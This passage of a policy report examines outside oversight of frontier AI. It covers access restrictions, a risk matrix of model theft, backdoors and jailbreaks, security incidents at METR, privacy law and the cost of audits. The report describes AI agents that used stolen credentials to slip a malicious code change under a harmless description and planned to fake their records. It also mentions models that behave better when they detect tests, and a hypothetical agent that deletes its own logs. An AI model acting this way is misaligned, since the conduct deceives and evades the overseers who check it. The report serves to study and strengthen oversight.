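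People do try to access restricted models. In April 2026, a small group on a private Discord chat began using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of the model's hacking ability. The group reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess the model's location. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had no evidence that the access extended beyond a supplier's systems.

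This leak came through a contractor, not an overseer. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access to the model, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Giving access to a handful of evaluators would barely have changed that number. The fear of helping attackers is well founded for working attack methods and for models without safeguards, but it is a poor reason to withhold the minutes of a meeting where managers approved a release.

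### Could access inform rivals?

Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the companies involved in its Frontier Risk Report, so one group has seen non-public information from four competitors.

But the companies' own staff may be a bigger risk than outside evaluators. Casper and colleagues note that developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, who know far more than a visiting auditor. Hurel and colleagues cite a trade-secret case that also involves an insider, a former Google employee whom American prosecutors accused of stealing information about its AI training systems. None of their examples involves an evaluator passing secrets to a competitor. This is only mildly reassuring, because few evaluators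 have had deep access for long and a rival that benefited would keep quiet.

A leaked model or attack method can endanger the public, whereas a leaked training method mainly weakens the company's lead over competitors. Anthropic argued in November that some details could help other developers move faster, which would make them a safety concern too. That argument is worth considering for a specific technique, but it could be used to justify withholding information about almost anything a company does well.

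### The RUSI risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues' report of May 2026 is the most systematic attempt to link types of access to these dangers. It comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), the London defence think tank, which consulted 39 experts from developers, evaluators, governments and elsewhere. Google, which supported the project, and the evaluators who took part both had an interest in how the taskforce judged outside access. One of the report's key recommendations is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

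The taskforce sorted the dangers into seven categories:

- Model theft: getting a working copy of the model, by taking the weights or by distillation.
- Capability reconstruction: learning enough about how the company built the model to make a similar one.
- Model manipulation: altering the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: getting around the safeguards without altering the model.
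- Accidental exposure: revealing sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: stealing an evaluator's login.
- Access persistence: using access that should have ended.

Theft corresponds to the claim about leaking the model, and reconstruction mostly to the claim about rivals. Manipulation and jailbreaks fall under the claim about attackers. The last three are ways any of the harms could occur. The matrix also has a column for weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, which the taskforce treats as an outcome.

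A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without this type of access. "Medium" access makes the attack easier but isn't the main way to carry it out, and "low" access contributes only indirectly. A dash means the taskforce gave no rating. The report's summary refers to six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows.

| Type of access | Theft | Recon-struction | Manipu-lation | Jailbreak | Weapon-isation | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Persistence |
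|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
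| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous type of access. They rate queries and evaluation results as the least risky overall, though they still rate the risk of jailbreaks from queries as "high". Every type of access carries some risk, so a developer can always cite one of these ratings to support a refusal.

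That would be a misuse of the matrix. Its ratings are expert judgements that the taskforce calls indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings cover how much a type of access would help an attacker, but they don't account for how likely an evaluator is to become one or let one in. The rows are also broad. "Reading internals" covers both weights and activations, so access to the activations from one layer gets the same "high" rating for theft as access to the whole model. The taskforce also considered only private evaluators and researchers, so a developer cannot cite the matrix as a judgement on access for regulators.

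### Attacks on an overseer

Overseers are themselves targets. In a post of 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the AI-written app silently switched off the Google login meant to protect the server, leaving it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent for its API key, the code that lets a program use a model. Over three weeks, the attacker used up about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR. METR's staff were slow to notice because their own tests often use a lot of computing, and they had no way to cap spending on the key. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive.

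In May, hackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins. They seemed to want money and may also have wanted access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had mistakenly exposed a tool for searching its database of test results. A bug in the tool could have revealed unpublished data, and the database wrongly included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had noticed the bug or obtained any non-public data.

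METR sorts its data into four levels. The lowest is published material and the second is unpublished work on public models. The third includes output from private models, hidden chains of thought, and keys to models without safeguards. The highest includes details of training, release dates and internal incidents. As far as METR knows, the attackers took nothing from the top two levels. This is METR's own account, although an outside security firm checked its findings about the March theft. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

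The incidents support the claim about attackers. If the stolen key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards, the thief might have been able to use it for three weeks. The incidents are weaker evidence that evaluators leak models, because an API key lets its holder use a model but not copy its weights. They also suggest that a developer should check the security of an evaluator's computer systems as closely as her loyalty.

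### Which safeguard answers which claim?

Developers who fear that a model will leak can have evaluators work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The evaluator can examine everything there, including the weights, but cannot take any material away. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors examine nuclear facilities on site. Sensitive material also stays off the evaluator's own systems, which attackers breached in METR's case. A secure room does little to keep trade secrets from rivals, because the evaluator will remember what she saw.

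Structured access offers similar protection when the evaluator works remotely, because only the results of her analysis leave the developer's servers. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, she develops her tests on a mock model that she can see in full, and the developer then runs them on the real one. Releasing the results still carries some risk, because certain combinations of weights and activations could let her reconstruct parts of the model.

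A secure enclave is a form of structured access that can also protect the evaluator's secrets. It is a processor that encrypts everything in its memory and signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the fingerprint before sending in their material. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used one in *Double Blind Evals* to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety prompts. The design keeps the model's weights from the evaluators and the prompts from Google, so Google cannot train on the prompts, even by accident.

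The pilot required more trust than its title suggests. Removing all of Google's proprietary code from the model's software was too difficult, so the auditing group AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the company that owns the computers, provided that company does not collude with the chip maker. In the pilot, that company was also the developer under evaluation. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge these limits. They add that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, not computing power, though the largest models will need enclaves that span many machines.

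Logged and time-limited accounts mainly address the concern about attackers. A key that expires is less useful to a thief, and an alert about unusual use might have ended the March theft within days. Logs can also reveal an evaluator who is collecting answers in bulk to copy a model. To keep evaluators' test questions private, the logs can record how much each evaluator downloads and when, but not the questions themselves, which would still catch most misuse.

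Vetting is meant to catch evaluators who are attackers or work for one. It would not have prevented the March theft, in which a trusted researcher made a mistake. Hurel and colleagues also propose checking an evaluator's security before granting access, and METR's experience suggests that this check matters more than vetting.

Confidentiality duties are meant mostly to keep secrets from rivals, and financial auditors have long worked under them. A confidentiality contract gives the evaluator a strong reason to keep a secret, though it cannot undo a leak. The contract should specify what it protects, such as the model's design or training methods, because a duty that covers all non-public information can also prevent her from saying what she found.

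In the talks that Reuters reported in October, the companies raised the idea of banning evaluators from working for rivals. Such a ban addresses only the fear that evaluators will inform rivals. It also limits the use of scarce skills and stops evaluators from comparing practices across companies. A cooling-off period for the individuals who saw a particular secret would meet the concern while restricting fewer people than a ban on their whole organisation.

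### "This is secret, so the overseer may not see it"

A developer that gives this answer needs more than the fact of secrecy. The conclusion follows only if all of these premises are true:

1. The material really is secret.
2. Its release would do serious harm.
3. Showing it to the overseer would create a real risk of release.
4. No condition short of refusal would reduce that risk enough.
5. The remaining risk outweighs what the overseer could find out.

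Companies sometimes overestimate how secret their information is. OpenAI had not published the widths of the two models that Carlini and colleagues studied, but anyone with $20 and the right method could have found them. Whether withholding is justified also depends on the kind of harm disclosure would cause. Releasing a dangerous model's weights could hurt many people, but releasing a memo about a skipped safety test would mostly hurt the company's reputation. That doesn't justify keeping the memo from overseers, because exposing such failures is part of their job.

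An overseer can see something without making it public, and arguments for withholding access most often fail because they overlook this. Employees, contractors and suppliers already see much of what companies call secret. If 200 people can query an unreleased model, the developer has to explain why two vetted evaluators would add significant risk. It may have a good reason, such as that an evaluator stores her results on an unprotected laptop, but she can then move her work to the developer's servers.

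Whether conditions can reduce the risk enough depends on the technology. Charnock and colleagues think they probably can, and point to similar safeguards in other industries. But they accept that tools such as enclaves need to become more efficient and easier to operate. Until then, a developer may be right that remote white-box access to its largest model is unsafe, but it could still offer access in a secure room.

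Weighing the remaining risk against the value of the audit takes judgement, and the developer has an interest in the outcome. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to specific requests and having someone adjudicate. Under most current agreements, the developer makes the final decision.

Developers can also restrict copying or publication without refusing access. Letting an overseer examine material but not take it away addresses most of the concern about a leaked model. A developer can also let her use material without revealing it, which can keep a training method from rivals or give the company time to fix a flaw before attackers hear of it. The public loses some of its ability to check her work, but she can still reach and publish a conclusion, as METR did in November, which may be impossible if the company refuses access.

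### A request for Heron's activations

Suppose the overseer of Heron, an invented model, asks for its activations (its internal signals) a month before release. She wants to know whether Heron recognises when she is testing it. The developer refuses, saying that the activations are secret and that the RUSI matrix rates access to them as a high risk for theft.

The risk of theft depends on what leaves the server. Suppose Heron's width is 8,000. The model calculates its word scores by multiplying the activations that enter its final layer by that layer's weights. If she could download both the activations and the full scores, she could work out the whole layer from about 8,000 words or word fragments, roughly a dozen pages. She doesn't need to download either, because she can send a probe to the server, train it there on labelled examples, and receive one number for each reply, such as 0.8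 for "probably suspects a test". To collect the same activations one number at a time, she would need 8,000 × 8,000, or 64 million, results. A cap of 100,000 results would prevent that and still leave plenty for her study.

To guard against attackers, the developer can give her an account that requires a physical security key, works only from agreed computers, and expires when the evaluation ends. If she finds a way to switch off Heron's refusals, she can tell the developer first and leave the method out of her public report. She can still publish that the refusals were easy to switch off.

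Rivals would learn very little from her results, which reveal neither Heron's width nor how the company trained it. A duty to keep quiet about any design details she learns is enough. Banning her from working for a competitor would be excessive, because she has seen almost nothing a competitor could use.

She also needs to keep her test prompts secret. It would not be enough for the developer to delete the prompts but keep the activations. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed text from the last-layer activations of GPT-2, an older model, and concluded that the activations were as sensitive as the text itself. The developer should therefore keep neither the prompts nor the activations, or run the evaluation in an enclave. The enclave's signed fingerprint could also help her confirm that her probe ran on the right model.

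These conditions suit an overseer who knows what to look for. If her probe fails, she may need to explore the raw activations, because single scores give too little information. Apollo Research expects that evaluators could do such sensitive work in protected and isolated environments. The developer could let her use a secure room, where she can examine any layer but can export data only after a check. It could reasonably refuse to let her take home a copy of Heron's weights, since she doesn't need one to answer her question.

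## How does privacy limit what AI overseers see?

Some of the records overseers want are about people who never agreed to an audit. A chatbot's logs contain what its users typed, which can include mentions of an illness or a confession. Training data can contain the names and photographs of people who have never used the product. An investigation into a release decision may involve reading staff messages, in which engineers also discuss their health or complain about a manager. A developer can't waive these people's privacy for an evaluator the way it can waive its own trade secrets.

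The Hugging Face investigation avoided most of this problem, because the transcripts that METR's investigators read recorded agents in a test, not customers.

### What only real records can show

Suppose Heron is now on sale, and the overseer wants to know how often it gives a dangerous answer to someone thinking of suicide. She writes 10,000 test conversations and finds a dangerous answer in 1% of them. To estimate how many people this affects, she needs to know how many users have such conversations. If 1 in 1,000 of Heron's 50 million weekly users has one, about 500 people a week get a dangerous answer. If 1 in 100,000 does, the number is about 5. She needs the logs to find out which estimate is closer.

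The 1% may also be wrong, because her invented users ask one clear question and stop, while a real user may write in slang after weeks of talking to Heron. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks that audits should cover, and both can develop over many conversations. Logs also show how a model behaves outside tests, which matters because it may behave better when it detects one.

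Some questions cannot be answered with synthetic data or by testing the model. For example, the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch has applied for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many read only the AI Overview, Google's machine-written summary.

An evaluator can use membership inference, which Tlaie and Farrell list among their privacy tests, to estimate from a model's outputs whether a particular record was in the training set. To find out how often her estimates are right, she needs to compare them with the actual training data. Staff messages can show who knew about a failed test, but they can also identify an engineer who privately objected to the release and doesn't want managers to know.

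### What data protection law allows

Two principles in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 limit what personal data overseers can read, though the regulation does not forbid them to read it. Under the first, purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not then use it in ways incompatible with them. Someone who tells Heron about a rash does so to get an answer, not to take part in an audit. Article 5 treats later use for scientific research or statistics as compatible if there are safeguards, which helps academics more than inspectors.

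Under data minimisation, a company may use only the data necessary for the purpose. If a count of dangerous answers is enough, the overseer should not get the conversations. This rule is hardest on an overseer who does not yet know what is wrong, because she can't easily show that a record is necessary. A narrow request may find only the problem she already suspected.

The company also needs a legal ground for handing over the data, which is easier to establish when the overseer has a right of access than when the company gives access voluntarily. The GDPR lets a company process personal data to meet a legal duty. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of European data protection authorities, accept that the duty to protect minors under the Digital Services Act (DSA) can provide this ground, if the processing is necessary and proportionate.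 An order under the AI Act could presumably do the same. A developer that invites an evaluator in has no such duty, so it would usually have to argue that its interest in the audit outweighs its users' interest in privacy.

Testing for discrimination often requires especially sensitive data. To learn whether a hiring model treats ethnic groups differently, testers usually have to know the applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR lets companies process only on a few grounds. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus added another exception, Article 4a of the AI Act, for detecting and correcting bias. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the provider of a high-risk system may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary and when synthetic or anonymised data would not work. The provider must also secure the data, limit its reuse, and delete it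 after correcting the bias. The exception also covers other AI systems and models.

Article 4a lets a company test itself for bias, but it does not itself give an overseer a right to see the test. An overseer who arrives after the company has corrected the bias and deleted the data may have only the company's account of what went wrong.

Deleting users' data as promised can destroy evidence in the same way. If Heron's developer erases chats after 30 days, and a family reports a dangerous answer after 45, the overseer cannot examine that conversation or similar ones from the same week. A court can suspend such a promise. In May 2025 a federal court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments to users, and its duty to keep new chats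 ended that September. An evaluator working under a contract cannot issue such an order, but she could ask the developer to keep a small random sample of chats for longer, with names removed, and to tell users about this.

### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

The EU already has a system for giving outsiders data about users. Article 40 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply to the company for data that is already public on the service, such as posts. Under Article 40(4), which took effect in October 2025, they apply to a national regulator for non-public data. This is usually Ireland's regulator, because most of the companies have their European base there. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. According to the Irish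 law firm Matheson, the company can seek amendments or challenge the request, and researchers can lose their access at any time.

This is an access right, although the regulator exercises it on the researcher's behalf. The AI Act has no comparable right, so an independent researcher cannot apply for a developer's data to study a question of her own.

The right has produced very little so far. By 19 May 2026 the regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that the researcher Katrin Weller told a conference in September that they had not approved any. Applicants need a data protection impact assessment, must meet international security standards, and must apply separately for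 each platform. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that AlgorithmWatch is already using such access to study AI Overviews. But AlgorithmWatch's own announcement describes only a request, and Weller's statement that no applications had been approved came later.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe their failed application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator turned them down on five of seven criteria. They had not proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. They had also said too little about their independence, their security, why they needed those data and dates, and what they would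 publish given data protection concerns. Their security standards were the same ones they had used in successful grant applications. They mostly blame themselves, and advise others to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

Data minimisation also makes access harder for researchers, because they have to justify requesting records they have never seen. The DSA requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the catalogues superficial.

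The system will soon apply to a chatbot, ChatGPT. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 because its search function had 159.1 million EU users. Researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including ordinary chats that do not search the web, but the question is open. If the rules exclude those chats, they might exclude many of the conversations most relevant to self-harm.

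### Using the data without exposing people

An overseer may not need to read anyone's conversations if a computer can analyse them and release only the result.

#### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a sealed type of processor, which Google used in its pilot. The developer supplies encrypted logs, and the overseer supplies a program, such as a classifier that flags dangerous answers. Once both have checked the software's fingerprint, the developer can be confident that the program will release only a total, and the overseer can be confident that nobody has altered the classifier. The enclave then decrypts the logs internally, runs the program and releases the total, such as 412 flagged answers.

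The enclave doesn't show her whether the developer supplied all the logs. It also doesn't make the number safe to release. If Heron has only one user in a village, a count for that village describes that person. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing the data. The developer first gives the overseer a commitment, which is a short code computed from the logs. The developer cannot later claim that the code came from different logs. They agree on a calculation, which could again be a count of flagged answers. The developer runs it on its own computers and sends her the result with a mathematical proof. Her computer checks the proof against the code, and a false result would almost certainly fail this check.

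The auditor does not have to trust the developer's hardware, and no conversation leaves the company. But the proof covers only the logs used to produce the code, so a developer could remove the worst chats first and still produce a valid proof. This would be harder if the developer committed to its logs every day, before anyone knew what an auditor would ask. The auditor also can't browse the logs for problems nobody thought to count. Producing a proof takes much more computing than the calculation itself.

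#### Totals with added noise

Adding noise limits what the published number itself can reveal about any one person. A computer counts the users who got a dangerous answer, counting each person at most once, then adds a random amount and releases only the sum. The usual standard is differential privacy, which sets the level of protection with a number called epsilon (ε). Adding or removing any one person's data may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.72. For a count, the noise often comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and has an average size of 1/ε.

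With ε = 0.1, the noise averages 10 in either direction and stays within 30 about 95% of the time. If the number of users who got a dangerous answer is 3 without Anna and would be 4 with her, any released figure is at most 1.105 times as likely in one case as in the other. Someone who sees the figure 9 therefore learns almost nothing about whether Anna was one of them.

Now suppose that 10,000 teenagers are trying a new version of Heron.

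| Teenagers who got a dangerous answer | Range of the released figure, 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0 | −30 to 30 |
| 4 | −26 to 34 |
| 400 | 370 to 430 |

The noise barely affects the estimate of a common harm, but it makes 4 cases hard to tell from none. If 4 teenagers got a dangerous answer, the released figure has a one-in-three chance of being zero or less, and it has the same chance of being 4 or more if none did.

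Noise can hide the harm because of the small count, not the low rate. At the same rate of 4 in 10,000, the true count among 10 million users would be 4,000, and the noise would still average 10. Noise therefore mostly hides harms confined to a small group or a new product.

With ε = 1, the noise would average only 1, and a figure of 4 or more would appear less than 1% of the time if nobody had received a dangerous answer. But Anna's presence could now make a result 2.7 times as likely. The overseer could cancel out most of the noise if she were able to ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, so the system has to limit how much she can ask.

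A better solution is to add noise only to what she publishes. In an enclave or a secure room, she could see the exact count of 4 and read those four conversations, which intrudes on far fewer people than reading those of all 10,000 users. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. That would preserve more detail than a count, but the overseer would have to trust the summary.

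### Genuine and convenient objections

X, formerly Twitter, refused to give researchers outside the EU access to public posts, citing data protection. Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that anyone who paid X at least $5,000 a month could get equivalent access. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) rejected X's argument. The law does not require researchers to be in the EU, and X was responsible for making any transfer abroad comply with the GDPR. The Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for its treatment of researchers. The GDPR does restrict transfers abroad, but X's willingness to sell the data makes privacy an unconvincing reason for refusing researchers.

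In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches for researchers, replacing users' names with numbers. This did not fully protect their privacy, and reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches.

A current dispute over Google's search data has elements of both. The EU's Digital Markets Act obliges Google to share anonymised search data with rivals. In April 2026 Google said its security team had linked searches to named users in less than two hours under the Commission's draft rules, in some cases with details such as a pregnancy, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Google had an interest in that result. Its own method released a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed 90% to 100% of unique searches, and only one company took a licence.

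The final rules of July 2026, described in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, separate each person's searches from one another, remove searches containing rare terms such as full names, and place every user in a group of at least 1,000. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches*, a legal analysis, calls the Commission's method a meaningful improvement on Google's but finds that some vulnerabilities remain. Google's warning was self-serving, but these vulnerabilities mean it was also at least partly right.

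An overseer can work with data without taking a copy away, unlike Google's rivals, which will receive data to use in their own products. But the overseer may still have to wait for access. In March 2025, the Commission asked for one week of Irish search data to check Google's method. PPC Land reports that the Commission got access in July, found inconsistencies, and did not receive a new dataset until September.

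Heron's developer could reasonably refuse to send the overseer the chats of 50 million users, but it would have a much weaker case for refusing to run her classifier on those chats in an enclave and let her read the few it flags.

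## How do cost, time and expertise limit oversight?

An overseer with every permission she needs still has to pay for her work and find people who can do it. Suppose she runs her classifier on one week of Heron's chats. If each of the 50 million users accounts for 2,000 tokens, she has to process 100 billion tokens, which costs $10,000 at 10 cents per million. Testing AI agents costs far more. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could afford their analysis only because OpenAI, the company they were examining, supplied the computing for free.

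### The bill for six days at OpenAI

METR estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for use of a company's models. That is about $67,000 a day, or about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts.

They spent so much because they could not have read the transcripts themselves. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read one. In six ten-hour days, the three investigators together could have read just over one. Reading all of them would take one person about a century of full-time work.

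The speed of the analysis also depended on OpenAI. The company at first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit at their request to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. Even so, they ran out of time for some questions, such as exactly how the agents planned to use a technique for faking their records. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing to reconstruct when every action happened, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

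METR calls the AI agents that did most of the reading "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The AI reader did not make clear that the change was malicious, and a second AI reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

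The AI readers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation could not have been done in six days without AI. Free credits therefore let the investigators get through the volume of material, but they were still short of expert attention, which is harder for a developer to donate.

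### How many runs does it take to see a rare failure?

Suppose an agent based on Heron deletes its own logs in 1 of every 10,000 runs. A company that runs it a million times a day would have about 100 such failures daily, but an overseer who tests it 1,000 times would probably see none.

If *p* is the chance of failure in one run, the chance that the run goes well is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

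1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a failure occurs with probability *p* on each run, an overseer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one needs *n* runs, where (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. With *p* = 0.0001, the overseer needs about 30,000 runs. With only 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing a failure is under 10%.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that long tests of hacking ability cost around $10 a run on average and less than $60 at most, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. The table shows what 30,000 runs would cost at different prices per run. The first and last prices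 are assumptions, and the last is 20 times AISI's average.

| Type of run | Cost per run | Cost of 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One short question and answer | $0.01 | $300 |
| Long hacking task, average | $10 | $300,000 |
| Long hacking task, near the maximum | $60 | $1.8 million |
| Task using a billion tokens | $200 | $6 million |

Spending these amounts gives the overseer a good chance of seeing one failure, but not a reliable estimate of how often such failures happen. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, the overseer would need to see around 100 failures, which would take a million runs and cost $10 million at $10 per run.

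Someone also has to notice the failure. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of normal runs would produce about 1,500 false alarms in 30,000 runs, and someone would have to check a long transcript for each alarm. She can use the formula to help decide how far to trust AI readers. If she checks 59 randomly chosen AI summaries and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the summaries contain an error she would have recognised.

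Time can be a tighter constraint than money. If every run used its full 50 million tokens, 30,000 runs would use 1.5 trillion tokens. That would take 26 days of continuous running at OpenAI's initial limit of 40 million tokens a minute, and less than three days at the final limit. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In five days at OpenAI's initial limit, an evaluator could complete 5,760 of these runs and would have a 44% chance of seeing the failure.

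She can save money by looking for situations that provoke the failure instead of waiting for it to happen by chance. More access to the model sometimes reduces the number of runs she needs, just as Goyal and colleagues found that more data and computing can partly replace access. But access to word probabilities helps much less with long tasks than with single replies, because they cannot show whether an agent will delete its logs after six hours of work.

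#### Cheap tests can make a model look weak

An overseer on a small budget may also stop each run too soon. When AISI raised the limit on each run from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks for the first time. In one simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The number of tokens a model can use in a test can greatly affect the overall result. AISI measures how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. A regulator who saw only the cheaper 2.5-million-token test might allow a release that the 50-million-token test would have put in doubt.

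Giving a model more computing during a test doesn't always reveal more about what it can do. On a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. It recommends publishing how results change with the budget, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that ended too early.

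### What the overseers can afford

AISI's *About* page lists £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute.

Its American counterpart, CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI), has far less money. Congress gave it $10 million in the last annual appropriation, according to a letter from members of the House, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). In January the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. A discussion draft in Congress would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), but Congress would still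 have to appropriate the money.

METR had an operating budget of around $8.2 million in 2025, according to *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, its entry in Impala's database of non-profits. METR lists about 25 technical staff besides its leadership.

The table compares these budgets with the cost of 30,000 long runs. AISI's funding is about $89 million at October's exchange rate.

| Overseer | Annual budget | Share needed at $60 a run | Share needed at $200 a run |
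|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | $89 million | 2% | 7% |
| CAISI | $10 million | 18% | 60% |
| METR | $8.2 million (2025) | 22% | 73% |

This is the price of looking for one rare failure in one model, not including pay for the people who design the test and read the results. The cost recurs with new versions of the model, because they may behave differently. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold.

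Developers rarely publish what they spend on testing their own models, so the closest comparison with AISI's funding is what they give away. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The full amount would be three times AISI's annual funding, although credits cost developers less to provide than customers would pay for them.

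An overseer can have enough money and still lack expertise. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. The Office pays METR for technical advice on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Barnes explains in *Quick takes* that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR needs staff who follow frontier research closely and has to compete with developers to hire them. An overseer that cannot match developers' pay may get the right documents but fail to notice what is missing from them, a problem that intelligence committees with few staff also face.

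Sharing tools and staff can reduce the cost. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary skills. These measures help when engineers are scarce, but they don't reduce the cost of each test run.

### What oversight costs the developer

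A developer has to set up secure accounts, prepare records and find employees to answer questions. OpenAI's staff did this for METR during their own investigation. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may have few people who know how to set up the necessary safeguards, and that those people may already be busy. They suggest appointing one person to co-ordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides spend less time negotiating.

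Delay can cost more than staff time. If Heron would earn $10 million a week, holding it back for 20 working days would postpone $40 million in revenue, over 100 times the cost of 30,000 runs at $10 each. But the developer can avoid much of the delay by letting outsiders start while its own tests are under way. Outside testing then delays release only if it continues after the model would otherwise have been ready, and the developer may spend some of that extra time fixing a flaw that would have been more expensive after release.

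Heavy duties can favour large firms because a test costs no less for a small company. A $2 million audit would take 0.02% of a developer's turnover if that turnover were $10 billion, but 10% if it were $20 million. The smaller firm might abandon its model or sell itself to a larger rival.

This is a good reason to vary the duties, but a weaker reason to have none. California and New York place their main duties on large developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend a basic level of audit for frontier AI in general and a stricter one for the companies closest to the state of the art. A threshold based on risk is better in principle than one based on revenue, since a small company can build a dangerous model. But a risk-based threshold could leave that company with a bill it cannot pay, unless a public body does the testing or covers part of the cost.

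### Who should pay?

If the developer pays, the evaluator's budget can grow with the work, but the developer may not hire her again. Anthropic's contract with Accenture has this weakness. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

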